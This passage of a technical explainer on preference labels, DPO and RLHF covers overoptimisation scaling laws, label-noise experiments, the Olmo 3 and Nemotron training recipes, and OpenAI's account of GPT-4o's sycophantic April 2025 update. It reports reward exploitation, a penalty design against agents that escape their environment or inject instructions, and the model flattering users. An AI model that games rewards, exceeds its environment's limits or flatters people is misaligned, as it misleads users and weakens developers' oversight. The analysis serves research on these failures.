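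Developers can correct a training loss in the same way, by averaging the loss over all the AI labels and adding the average difference between the human-label and AI-label losses on the sample that people labelled. This removes the bias from the overall loss but leaves the individual AI labels unchanged. It also conflicts with routing, because if people label only the hard pairs, the judge looks worse than it is and the correction is too large. A developer who wants to use both has to give every pair a known, nonzero chance of being sent to a person, and give more weight to the labelled pairs that were less likely to be chosen.

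### What each approach asks of the developer

| Approach | What has to be true | Human work that remains | Added tuning parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label from how the pair was made | The larger model, encouraging prompt or lower noise gives the better result on average | Choosing the contrast, writing prompts or recording demonstrations | Size of the gap, wording of the prompts, noise levels |
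| Guesses from a few labels | High confidence or a high score usually means the guess is right | A small labelled set that covers the main kinds of case | Thresholds, loss weights, batch ratio, crop length, assumed share of good answers |
| Routing | The router finds pairs on which people do better than the judge | 6–7% of the labels in *RLTHF* | Routing rule, size of the human share |
| Statistical correction | The human sample is random, or its selection chances are known | About two-thirds of the labels with a judge that agrees with people 78% of the time | Weight k, sample size |

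Of these methods, only statistical correction includes a measurement of its error. The others need a separate check, but a small one can be enough to catch a failed assumption. If people label 200 random pairs and agree with the automatic labels on 80% of them, the standard error of that agreement rate is under three percentage points. By Lambert's estimate, the human labels would cost a few hundred dollars.

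Choosing the added parameters takes more evidence than that. Geng and colleagues could tune on benchmarks with known answers, and SURF's developers could measure every robot against the true reward. A developer with only 600 human labels might set aside 200 to compare settings, but differences of two or three points between reward models would be hard to tell from chance. For that developer, a method whose default values work across tasks is more useful than one that does slightly better after extensive tuning.

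## Tests that vary the number and accuracy of labels

A developer with 600 human labels cannot easily tell how the policy would have turned out with 60,000, or how much harm the wrong labels did. Researchers can study both questions by using a large reward model in place of human labellers. They treat its score as the true preference, called the gold reward, and use it to label as many pairs as they want. They train a smaller reward model on those labels, and train a policy to produce answers that the smaller model scores highly. They then score the answers with the gold model, which the training never used directly. This method applies the robotics researchers' scripted teacher to text, and the experimenter can corrupt the labels in the same way.

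The gold model is also a neural network, so smaller networks may be able to copy its preferences more easily than people's. The design is therefore better for showing how results change with the number and accuracy of labels than for predicting how many human labels a project needs.

### Where the gold reward peaks

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one with the higher gold score, so the labels contained no errors. The reward models trained on these labels had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

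The researchers optimised against these models using PPO, as in ordinary RLHF, and best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged, generates n answers from it, and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. This selection still changes the distribution of answers, and the KL divergence from the original model is log n − (n − 1)/n. That is 0.6 for n = 4, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000.

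With both methods the gold reward rose and then fell, while the learned reward kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward followed these curves:

best-of-n: gold = d × (a − c × d)

reinforcement learning: gold = d × (a − c × log d)

The numbers a and c (α and β in the paper, where β is not the KL weight) depend on the reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2c). With invented values of a = 1 and c = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5. This is a KL divergence of 6.25, or choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. At a divergence of 16, the gain has fallen to 0.8. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

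Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than the other method to reach the peak and to pass it, so the same divergence does not mean the same amount of optimisation in both. The divergence at the peak varied less within one method. A 6B policy gained less from training than a 1.2B policy, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

More labels raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation. Below about 2,000 labels, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over the same labels gave no higher gold reward than one pass, but one pass over four times as many labels raised it substantially, so the benefit came from new information rather than longer training. Gao and colleagues could not find a simple formula for how a and c depend on the number of labels.

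They also varied the KL penalty in PPO, using a policy and a reward model with 1.2B parameters each. At any given KL divergence, the gold reward was the same with or without the penalty, but the penalty raised the learned reward, which widened the gap between the two. The penalty affected the gold reward only by stopping the policy earlier on the same curve. If this holds generally, a developer could train once without a penalty, save the policy at intervals and pick the best version, instead of testing many values of the penalty's weight, β. But the researchers warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to other hyperparameters. PPO also limits the size of each update, which slows the policy's drift from its starting point even when β is zero.

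### The same rise and fall without a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether DPO has this problem even though it has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. They also tested IPO and SLiC, a related method whose loss for a pair is zero once the margin is wide enough. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β for each. In place of a gold reward, they used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with the dataset's own.

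All three methods showed the same rise and fall. As β decreased and the policy moved further from the reference model, the win rate first improved and then got worse. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates well, with about half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. (A quadratic in d did about as well, so the data do not single out the logarithm.)

With small values of β, the 6.9B models typically reached their best win rate after a quarter of one pass over the data, then got worse as the KL divergence kept growing. The 1B model moved furthest from the reference model and started to overoptimise almost at once. IPO kept the policy closer to the reference model than DPO did at the same β, which is consistent with Azar and colleagues' argument about its bounded target. The 6.9B model trained with IPO showed little or no overoptimisation.

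For DPO and SLiC, neither the training loss nor the training accuracy (the share of pairs ranked correctly) correlated much with the win rate. IPO's training accuracy correlated weakly with the win rate, but only because larger models did better on both.

### How far a given number of labels can take a policy

These experiments show that a policy can move too far, but not how the safe distance depends on the number of labels. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed a rule. With M labels and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain in gold reward grows in proportion to

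√min(log M, K)

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. A developer with more labels can let the policy move further, but K should grow only logarithmically with M.

The proof uses a simplified setting in which each possible answer has a gold reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For each new question, a random fraction p of these answers is suitable. The policy knows the labels and must pick a suitable answer.

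A policy that picks blindly gets the average reward. By a standard inequality, a policy whose KL divergence from blind choice is K can exceed that average by at most K/t + tσ²/2 in expectation, for any positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The other limit comes from the labels. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the policy knows nothing about the rest. At best, then, it can pick the best suitable answer among those 2M, of which about 2pM are suitable. The highest of N draws from a bell curve is on average no more than σ√(2 log N) above the mean. Allowing for the chance that no labelled answer is suitable, the two limits together give

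gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

With σ = 1, p = 0.01 and 100,000 labels, log(1 + 2pM) is 7.6. At K = 2, the gain cannot exceed 2, even with more labels. Once K reaches 7.6, the limit stays at 3.9, and only more labels would raise it.

Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can come close to this limit. They take about √(2M) answers and compare every pair once, which uses all M labels and reveals the full ranking. Picking the best of a random group of about e^K suitable answers then comes within a factor of about √2 of the limit when M and K are large. If the labels contain Bradley–Terry errors, ranking the answers by the share of comparisons they win still works, because each answer is compared many times and the errors average out. Errors therefore change the size of the guaranteed gain but not how it depends on M and K.

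We can translate this into a KL weight. When rewards follow a bell curve, the best policy for a weight β has a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²), so β should equal σ/√(2K) to give a divergence of K. If K is set to log M, going from 600 labels to 300,000 raises √log M only from 2.53 to 3.55, and the best β falls from 0.28σ to 0.20σ. If only one answer in a hundred is suitable and K is set to log(pM), the same increase in labels should reduce β by about half. Both changes are small compared with the thirtyfold differences in the best DPO coefficient that Gorbatovski and colleagues found between models and tasks.

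The rule predicts the point where extra KL divergence stops helping, but not the drop in performance beyond it. In the proof, the reward estimate makes the best possible use of the labels, so extra KL divergence neither helps nor hurts. Real reward models have worse errors, which reduce performance when K exceeds the right value.

### The test with 600 to 300,000 labels

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold judge of 70 billion parameters. Their reward models were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 labels. For each of 128 new questions, a fixed policy wrote 8,192 answers, and the reward model chose among n of them. Each reward model's score was its peak gold reward over all values of n.

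For the 0.6B reward model with error-free labels, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward across ten dataset sizes. A line in √M explained 80.3% and a line in M explained 57.1%, so diminishing returns are well established. The exact form is less certain, because a line in log M explained 99.0%, which was not statistically significantly different from the √log M result. For the two larger reward models with error-free labels, √log M fit significantly better than log M.

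In a second condition, the researchers sampled labels from the Bradley–Terry model, and this reversed 33.6% of them. The formula still explained 94.7–96.3% of the variation for the 0.6B and 1.7B reward models, although log M fitted very slightly better for the 0.6B model.

The 500-fold increase in labels raises √log M by 40%, but the reward did not necessarily rise by 40%, since the fitted lines did not have to pass through zero. The numbers of questions and training updates also increased with the number of labels. Each question had 300 pairs, so the smallest dataset covered two questions and the largest 1,000. Each update used 600 labels, so the reward model received one update with the smallest dataset and 500 with the largest. Gao and colleagues had separated the effect of new labels from that of extra training by repeating passes over the same data, but this study has no such comparison.

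The advice about K has less support than the curve for M. The researchers fitted the height of each peak against M but did not check whether the KL divergence at the peak grew with log M. Choosing among 8,192 answers, the largest number tested, allows a divergence of only 8.0, while log M reaches 12.6. Unless p is about 0.01 or lower, the search may have ended before the ideal point. The researchers selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, and they leave human labels and policy training to future work.

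### Reversing labels on purpose

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, trained policies on corrupted labels. (This is a different Gao, at Google.) They used DPO to train 770-million-parameter T5 models to write summaries and helpful replies, and an 11B gold model labelled the pairs. They made between 5% and 50% of the labels wrong by spreading errors evenly over all pairs, by drawing them from the Bradley–Terry formula so that they fell mostly on close pairs, or by adding random amounts to each answer's gold score. They ran each setting with five to ten random seeds, far more than in the large language-model sweeps.

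When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, raising the error rate by ten percentage points lowered the win rate against the starting model by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model when 45% of labels were wrong, but made it slightly worse at 50%, where the labels carry no information. At equal error rates, the three kinds of error lowered the win rate by about the same amount.

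Some arithmetic suggests why the damage accelerates. If answers with a certain trait win 55% of comparisons, random errors that reverse some of the verdicts shrink that lead over 50%. The number of labels needed to detect the lead with the same certainty grows with the square of the factor by which it shrinks.

| Labels reversed | Observed share of wins | Labels needed, relative to none reversed |
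|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55% | 1 |
| 10% | 54% | 1.6 |
| 20% | 53% | 2.8 |
| 30% | 52% | 6.3 |
| 40% | 51% | 25 |
| 45% | 50.5% | 100 |

At a 40% error rate, 100,000 labels are about as useful as 4,000 correct ones. By the √log M rule, that should reduce the achievable gain by only about 15%, which looks small compared with the losses in this experiment. Win rates and rewards are different scales, so the two results need not conflict. Aouad and colleagues also used the gold reward to find the best n for every dataset, whereas the T5 policies all trained with a coefficient of 0.5. Part of the steep loss may therefore come from poor use of the labels rather than a lack of information in them.

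Gao, Alon and Metzler tried countering label errors with stronger KL regularisation (a larger β) and found no general benefit. In some cases it lowered the win rate further. DPO's optimum helps to explain this. If 90% of people would prefer an answer and errors reverse 20% of the verdicts, the observed share is 74%. The margin at DPO's optimum is then less than half as wide, so the errors already reduce how far the policy moves from the reference model, and raising β reduces it further.

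Removing doubtful pairs worked better, at least for errors concentrated on close pairs. The researchers kept only pairs whose gold scores implied a confidence of at least 80% in the better answer. This discarded more than half the data but still improved results for both the Bradley–Terry errors and the errors in the scores. It did not help with evenly spread errors, which are as common on clear pairs as on close ones. The experiment makes the method look better than it would in practice, because the confidence came from the gold model. A developer would have to estimate it with a model trained on the same faulty labels, or with an AI judge.

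### Losses that expect wrong labels

Several successors of DPO change the loss instead. Write L(h) for the DPO loss −log σ(h), where h is β_DPO times the margin, and ε for the share of labels the developer believes to be wrong. Conservative DPO (cDPO) applies label smoothing, and robust DPO (rDPO), by Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, subtracts the reversed loss instead of adding it:

cDPO: (1 − ε) × L(h) + ε × L(−h)

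rDPO: [(1 − ε) × L(h) − ε × L(−h)] / (1 − 2ε)

Label smoothing, which Lee and colleagues had tried on a simulated robot, gives the margin on every pair a finite target, so the policy stops changing once it reaches that target, even if all the labels agree. But random label errors already weaken the preferences the policy learns, and smoothing weakens them further. Robust DPO corrects for the effect of the errors. If they do reverse the assumed share ε of the labels, its loss averaged over many labels equals the DPO loss on correct labels. However, the correction increases the effect of each label. At ε = 0.4, it gives the loss on the recorded label a weight of 3 and the loss on the reversed label a weight of −2, so it needs many labels to average out the noise. The loss on a single pair also has no minimum, and unlike DPO's, its gradient with respect to the margin never approaches zero.

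Both methods need an estimate of ε. Dr. DPO, which Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, introduced, reduces the influence of pairs whose labels the policy finds improbable:

loss = −β′ × log(average over pairs of σ(h)^(1/β′))

The new parameter β′ sets how strongly the method discounts such pairs. If the policy gives one pair an implied probability of 90% and another 20%, ordinary DPO weights the second pair eight times as heavily as the first. With β′ = 1 the factor is 1.8, and with β′ = 0.5 it is 0.4, so the second pair counts for less than the first. As β′ grows, the method approaches ordinary DPO.

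*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) extends the same idea. Its loss adds a bounded term, σ(−h), weighted α times as heavily as the DPO term, where α is normally 14. When the policy strongly disagrees with a label, DPO doubles the pair's weight in the gradient from its value at the start of training, while ROPO reduces it to about a quarter of its starting value. The method also discards the 20% of pairs with the highest loss and replaces them with new pairs, in which an answer from the dataset is labeled better than a new one from the policy. Because this filter uses the policy's disagreement with the label as well as how close the pair is, it can find label errors that are spread evenly across pairs, which the filter in the T5 experiment could not.

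Liang and colleagues compared the methods after reversing some labels at random. The table gives Mistral 7B's win rates, as judged by GPT-4, against an older OpenAI model for UltraFeedback and against the dataset's preferred summaries for the Reddit posts.

| Method | UltraFeedback, none reversed | UltraFeedback, 40% reversed | Summaries, none reversed | Summaries, 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
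| DPO | 90.6% | 82.7% | 63.0% | 49.6% |
| IPO | 88.5% | 82.9% | 62.0% | 45.2% |
| cDPO | 76.3% | 58.9% | 59.4% | 49.4% |
| rDPO | 87.0% | 83.2% | 62.4% | 52.6% |
| ROPO | **91.1%** | **87.7%** | **79.0%** | **75.8%** |

Label smoothing did worse than plain DPO throughout. Robust DPO's score fell less than DPO's when labels were wrong, but it started lower and finished only slightly ahead. ROPO's score fell least. Tolerance of reversed labels can't be its only advantage, because it led by 16 points on summaries before any were reversed. Liang and colleagues attribute this lead to errors already in the dataset. The extra pairs made from the policy's own answers are another possible reason, although on UltraFeedback they added only 1.6 points with no labels reversed and slightly lowered the score with 40% reversed.

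The tests of Dr. DPO, on Pythia 2.8B and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, have a similar problem. Dr. DPO ranked 66.2% of test pairs correctly with the original labels and 58.8% with 40% of them reversed, compared with 63.6% and 55.2% for DPO. Its lead grew only from 2.6 to 3.6 points, so the added errors don't explain most of it. Its win rate is harder to interpret because it rose from 56.7% to 61.7% when 40% of the labels were reversed, which no theory of label noise predicts. Wu and colleagues recommend β′ = 1 as a default but found that the best value fell as the error rate rose.

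Each of these comparisons comes from the inventors of the winning method. They also all used randomly reversed labels, the kind of error the methods were designed to handle.

### Errors that more labels do not remove

Random errors are as likely to favour one kind of answer as another. As long as they reverse fewer than half the verdicts, the better answer still wins most comparisons, and enough labels will reveal it. More labels don't correct a consistent bias, because it always favours the same kind of answer. Suppose people choose the longer of two answers 45% of the time, while an AI judge chooses it 60% of the time. A hundred of the judge's labels give an estimate of 60%, with a standard error of five points. Ten thousand labels reduce the standard error to half a point but leave the estimate at 60%, so the wrong conclusion that people prefer longer answers appears more certain.

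This difference affects how a developer should set β. In the earlier example with three answers, the best KL weight was about 1.1 because answer C was overrated. If C was overrated because a few labellers happened to misjudge it, more labels will correct its score, and the developer can then safely lower β. If labellers regularly mistake a confident fabrication for expertise, the best weight stays near 1.1 however many labels they supply. The √log M rule covers only the first case, where the errors are random departures from the true reward.

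Gao and colleagues give a further reason to think that random error is not the whole cause of overoptimisation. If the learned score equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread, then choosing answers whose learned score is 2 points higher raises the gold reward by 1 point on average. The noise halves the gain but never turns it into a loss. In their experiments the gold reward did fall, so the errors either had a different distribution or were systematic. Their labels contained no errors, so a reward model can evidently produce such faults itself when it has too few training examples or parameters.

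*Learning from Saturated Data* (Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2026) describes a judge whose rankings were worse for training than random ones. The study used school mathematics questions that Qwen3-1.7B-Base had answered correctly in all eight attempts, and had the same model rank the eight solutions by comparing them in pairs. Its rankings had a correlation of −0.20 with those of a much stronger judge, Qwen3-30B. The model was then trained with a method that imitates the top solution and also learns from the ranking of all eight. It answered 67.8% of test questions correctly before training, 70.3% after training on the strong judge's rankings, 64.6% after training on random rankings, and 55.4% after training on its own rankings.

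The model learns nothing useful from random rankings, but it learns something false from rankings that are wrong in a consistent direction. DPO, which used only the top and bottom solution for each question, was less affected. It reached 69.3% with the model's own labels, 67.7% with random ones and 75.5% with the strong judge's. None of these experiments gradually increased the number of biased labels, so the claim that adding more would not help rests on the statistical argument.

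### Self-judged pairs and the weight β

Hiss and colleagues also ran a sweep involving both label quality and β. The task was to calculate long sums of additions and subtractions. The model trained on easy sums that it always got right, using its own judgements to label which of its correct solutions were preferred. It was then tested on 200 harder sums. On the easy sums, its rankings had a correlation of only 0.15 with the strong judge's.

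| Training | Single answers correct | At least one of eight answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.63% | 51.5% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 5.06% | 26.0% |
| DPO, β = 0.3 | 6.50% | 31.0% |
| DPO, β = 0.5 | 8.75% | 38.0% |
| DPO, β = 2 | 12.81% | 52.0% |
| DPO, β = 5 | 13.56% | 53.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | **14.62%** | 51.0% |

With β at the common default of 0.1, DPO halved the model's accuracy. With β at 5, DPO improved on the untrained model, but single answers were still right about one percentage point less often than after supervised fine-tuning, which needs no preference labels. With only 200 questions, that gap could be due to chance. All five DPO runs list the same learning rate (0.000005) and four passes over the data. The study used batch sizes from 2 to 16 but does not report which one each run used, so β is the only recorded difference between the runs, though batch size may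 also have differed.

Hiss and colleagues suggest that the need for a large β probably reflects noisy labels. This is plausible because a larger β makes DPO stop pushing a pair apart sooner. The pair's weight in the gradient falls to a tenth of its initial value at a margin of about 29 when β is 0.1, and at a margin of 0.6 when β is 5. If the labels contain little information about which solution is better, a policy that moves far to fit them mostly learns noise. But the work they cite in support, by Geng and colleagues, uses coefficients that only look large because its loss averages log-probabilities over tokens.

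A lower learning rate or earlier stopping might also have rescued the run at β = 0.1. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that policies trained with a small β were often at their best after a quarter of one pass through the training data, and this run made four passes.

Other studies found different results. A larger β did not improve the T5 policies, even when many labels were wrong. Wu and colleagues found that lowering β did not undo the damage from reversing 40% of the labels. They also found that the best β is lower when the starting model is poor. In an experiment with film reviews, they trained the reference model entirely on low-quality text, and a β of 0.01 then did better than 0.1, presumably because there was less reason to stay close to such a model.

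The best direction to adjust β may change as labels accumulate, even if their error rate stays the same. Under the formula β_DPO = β/s, noisier labels mean a larger s, so keeping the same KL weight requires a smaller coefficient. This seems to contradict the self-judged sweep, but it assumes enough labels for the errors to cancel. With only one pair per question, the policy can fit the errors, and a larger coefficient limits the harm.

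Testing whether label quality caused the result would require repeating the sweep on the same sums with the strong judge's labels, and searching over the learning rate and the number of passes at each β. If β = 5 still performed best, the noise in the self-judged pairs would not explain the result.

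## What deployed systems and their developers' reports show

*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its family of open models of the same name, lists the settings for each stage of training and describes several attempts that failed. The settings include a DPO coefficient, β, of 5. The same value did best on Hiss and colleagues' sums, but the match is a coincidence because Olmo 3's loss divides each answer's log-ratio by the answer's length, which puts β on a different scale.

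### One symbol, two scales

The institute also published its settings for an earlier model in *OLMo* (2024), so we can compare one developer's practice across two generations. The Think models write out their reasoning before answering, and the Instruct model answers directly.

| Model | DPO loss | β_DPO | Learning rate (millionths) | Passes | Source of labels | Choice of settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
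| OLMo 7B | Ordinary | 0.1 | 0.5 | 3 | AI ratings | Followed an earlier recipe |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | Divided by length | 5 | 0.08 | 1 | Size of the answering model | Sweep of learning rate and number of pairs |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | Divided by length | 5 | 0.07 | 1 | Size of the answering model | Sweep of learning rate and number of pairs |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | Divided by length | 5 | 1 | 1 | Model size and a GPT judge | The same sweep, plus limits on length |

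A coefficient of 5 in the length-divided loss has the same effect as 0.1 in the ordinary loss for a 50-token answer, 0.01 for a 500-token answer, and 0.0005 for a 10,000-token answer, a common length for written-out reasoning. Olmo 3's coefficient therefore constrains the policy less than OLMo's on any answer longer than 50 tokens, even though it is fifty times larger.

When the two answers in a pair differ in length, no single coefficient in the ordinary loss has the same effect as dividing by length. With β = 5, a preferred answer of 250 tokens and a rejected one of 1,000, the length-divided loss multiplies the first log-ratio by 0.02 and the second by 0.005. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the ordinary loss for a small Llama model and the length-divided loss, also with β = 5, for OLMo 2.

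The learning rates are easier to compare. The 7B Instruct model's rate was more than twelve times the 7B Think model's, with the same coefficient and the same 128 pairs per update. The two models had different starting points, different data and answers of very different lengths, and any of these could explain the gap. Mahadik and colleagues found that the Instruct model's rate, one millionth, was the best overall for an 8B Qwen3 model on the same preference data. This is mildly reassuring, although they searched coefficients on the ordinary scale.

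A post-training recipe can fail to carry over from one base model to another, even within one institute. The developers of Tülu 3 applied its methods to Llama 3.1, and their institute later used similar methods on its own base models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that these models needed significantly higher learning rates. For DPO on the 32B model, the developers tried five rates between 0.8 × 10⁻⁶ and 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, and 2 × 10⁻⁶ worked best.

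Reports like these are good evidence of what developers do but weak evidence that a particular setting improved a model. A new release usually changes the base model, the data and several settings at once, and developers seldom publish the settings that did badly. InstructGPT's developers were a partial exception, since they reported that raising the KL weight failed to repair the model's reading-comprehension scores.

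### Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty

After DPO, the Olmo models go through reinforcement learning. OLMo 2 still had a KL penalty at this stage, with a weight of 0.05 for the 7B model and 0.1 for the 32B model. For the 13B model, the weight was 0.1 in the first and final runs and 0.03 in the second.

We can't tell from these numbers whether OLMo 2 stayed closer to its reference model than InstructGPT did with a KL weight of 0.02, because the weight's effect depends on the scale of the reward.

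Olmo 3's developers removed the KL penalty. They describe this as common practice and say it allows larger changes to the policy without causing overoptimisation or instability. The algorithm still restrains the policy by comparing each token's probability under the current policy with its probability under the recent version that wrote the answer. It stops rewarding a change once the ratio of the two goes above 1.272 or below 0.8. Because the recent version also changes as training continues, many small updates can still carry the model a long way from where it began. The length of the run therefore matters more, which fits the finding by Gao, Schulman and Hilton that a KL penalty helped only by stopping the policy earlier. The 7B Think model trained for 1,400 updates and the 32B model for 750.

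The choice of tasks also seems to restrain the policy. When Olmo 3's developers trained a 7B model only to follow precise, checkable instructions, its score on a test of such instructions rose but its AlpacaEval score fell. Training on a mixture of mathematics, code, instructions and chat avoided this trade-off. The mixture gave lower training rewards in each domain than training on that domain alone, but test scores were no worse. The developers suggest that mixing reduces the model's tendency to exploit any one reward. If so, the mixture partly replaces the KL penalty, and dropping the penalty while training on a single reward is riskier than what Olmo 3's developers did.

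Like *Olmo 3*, *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes training without a KL penalty, in five runs that started from a large NVIDIA model.

### Who supplies the labels now

Olmo 3's developers built its preference data without having people choose between answers. For the Think models, the preferred answer in every pair came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, following the rule Geng and colleagues had tested of preferring the larger model's answer. On ten benchmarks, the larger model averaged 83.2 and the smaller one 35.1. A development version of Olmo 3 Think 7B averaged 70.3 before training on these pairs. Training it further to imitate the larger model's answers lowered its average to 64.5, whereas DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9.

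The developers did not use a judge here because a judge needs varied answers to choose from, and few open models show their reasoning. For the Instruct model, which doesn't need reasoning traces, they added pairs labelled by a GPT model.

In their first attempt at those pairs, they replaced GPT-4o, which had scored answers to 271,000 prompts for Tülu 3, with the newer GPT-4.1 and used better models to write the answers. The new data gave no gain over the older OLMo 2 data and sometimes did worse. They suspect that nearly all the new answers were good, which left little difference between the preferred and the rejected one. So they had weaker models contribute an answer to every prompt and always used the worst answer as the rejected one. The resulting pairs clearly beat the old data. Checking only the judge's accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because the labels could all have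 been right.

Performance rose with the number of pairs up to a point that depended on the task and then fell, so the developers treated that number as a tuning parameter. Adding more programming questions lowered the scores on programming tests. Developers rarely publish such failures, and these suggest that the pairs a developer chooses to label can matter as much as who labels them.

NVIDIA uses human judgement at a different point, in training the judge. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the judge is a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, further trained with the framework behind HelpSteer3, NVIDIA's set of human preference labels. During reinforcement learning, the judge compares every pair of answers that the policy writes to a prompt. Sixteen answers would require 120 comparisons for one prompt, far too many for people to make. The policy therefore learns human preferences through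 the judge, along with any errors the judge has learned. The prompts come from HelpSteer3, from a public collection of human comparisons from a chatbot-ranking site, and from a synthetic set about safety. NVIDIA took this dataset and most of the method from an earlier model of December 2025, for which *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a separate RLHF stage.

The released versions of the newest Nemotron models may not have been trained on preferences directly. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes training several specialised teacher models, then having one student learn from all of them using answers the student writes itself. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes an "alignment teacher" trained mainly with RLHF to chat well and match human preferences. The developers gave it newly collected preference data along with the earlier mixture. Even if they published the KL weight for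 such a teacher, we could not use it to work out how far the student ended up from its own starting point.

In Constitutional AI, Anthropic kept human labels for helpfulness but used a model to label harmlessness. Written principles, which Anthropic calls a constitution, guided both the labelling model and the model being trained as it criticised and revised its own harmful answers.

The mix of human and AI labels used to train the best-known chatbots is unknown, although Lambert writes that professional workforces generate the datasets for the most popular language models. Meta collected Llama 2's human preference data in 14 stages. Many new teams skip human preference data and use AI feedback or a ready-made reward model. Apart from preference labels, Lambert sees demand for human work mainly in writing prompts and in tasks at the limit of what models can do.

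People also decide which trained model to release. Olmo 3's developers read answers from candidate versions in what they call "vibe tests". For the Instruct model, they continued training two DPO versions with reinforcement learning, one with the best average score and one that scored slightly lower but whose answers readers liked better.

### Judging against written criteria

Olmo 3's reinforcement learning uses Qwen3 32B, with its reasoning mode turned off, to judge chat answers, which a program can't check. The judge is instructed to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, creativity, level of detail and the user's own constraints, then give a short explanation and one score from 1 to 10. For some prompts, the judge also receives a reference answer, with a warning that other answers may be equally good.

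For Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA replaced the single overall score with the average of separate scores for each criterion. This makes the judgement easier to inspect, but it also means that the choice of criteria determines how much each quality counts towards the reward. Suppose a judge scores two answers from 1 to 5 for accuracy, tone and brevity. The first gets 5, 3 and 1, an average of 3. The second gets 2, 4 and 4, an average of 3.3, and wins although it is much less accurate. If the developer splits accuracy into separate criteria for facts and reasoning, and each answer keeps its accuracy score on both, the first wins by 3.5 to 3, even though the developer hasn't explicitly changed any weights.

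NVIDIA also changed what the judge compares. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, the judge compared the policy's answers with one another in a cycle. For 3.5 Super, it compares every answer with a fixed answer from Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, which holds all answers to the same standard. Once the policy wins nearly every comparison, though, verdicts alone would hardly distinguish its answers, so training has to rely on the scores.

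The five later runs on Nemotron 3.5 Super include a stricter use of criteria. In tasks where the model operates software tools, the reward is normally the share c of required criteria that it meets, less a deduction for forbidden content. If the model breaks a prohibition on changing its environment, or causes a side effect nobody asked for, the reward becomes

0.25 × c − 0.25

A model that completes the whole task but causes such a side effect therefore scores 0, the same as a model that does nothing. A model that tries to reach the system behind the test, or to inject instructions, scores −0.25 regardless of how much of the task it completes. With a plain average over criteria, enough small successes would outweigh one serious violation.

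All of these developers also had to deal with length. Larger models write longer answers and GPT judges tend to prefer them, so both of Olmo 3's sources of preference labels favoured longer answers. Its developers limited the difference between the two answers to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn data. Nemotron-Cascade 2 adjusts rewards for length and gives a bonus to concise answers that are good enough. One of the five later runs takes up to 0.25 off the reward of a long response if it scored no better than its group's average. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* had suggested controlling length during training but did not test it. Developers now do this routinely, and each method adds a threshold or weight to choose.

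### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of a reward mix in a widely used product came from an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI said had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI released the update over two days, 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about a day.

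OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI's follow-up on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gave more detail and was more cautious about the causes.

OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals at once. The signals measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The relative weights of these signals shape the final model. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory of past conversations and included fresher data.

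According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. As a hypothetical example, suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering answer 1.5 points higher. If the developer adds one new signal with a weight of 0.25 and leaves 0.75 for the main signal, the honest answer still leads by 0.375. Adding only the other new signal gives the same result. If the developer adds both at 0.25 each, the main signal's weight falls to 0.5 and the flattering answer leads by 0.25.

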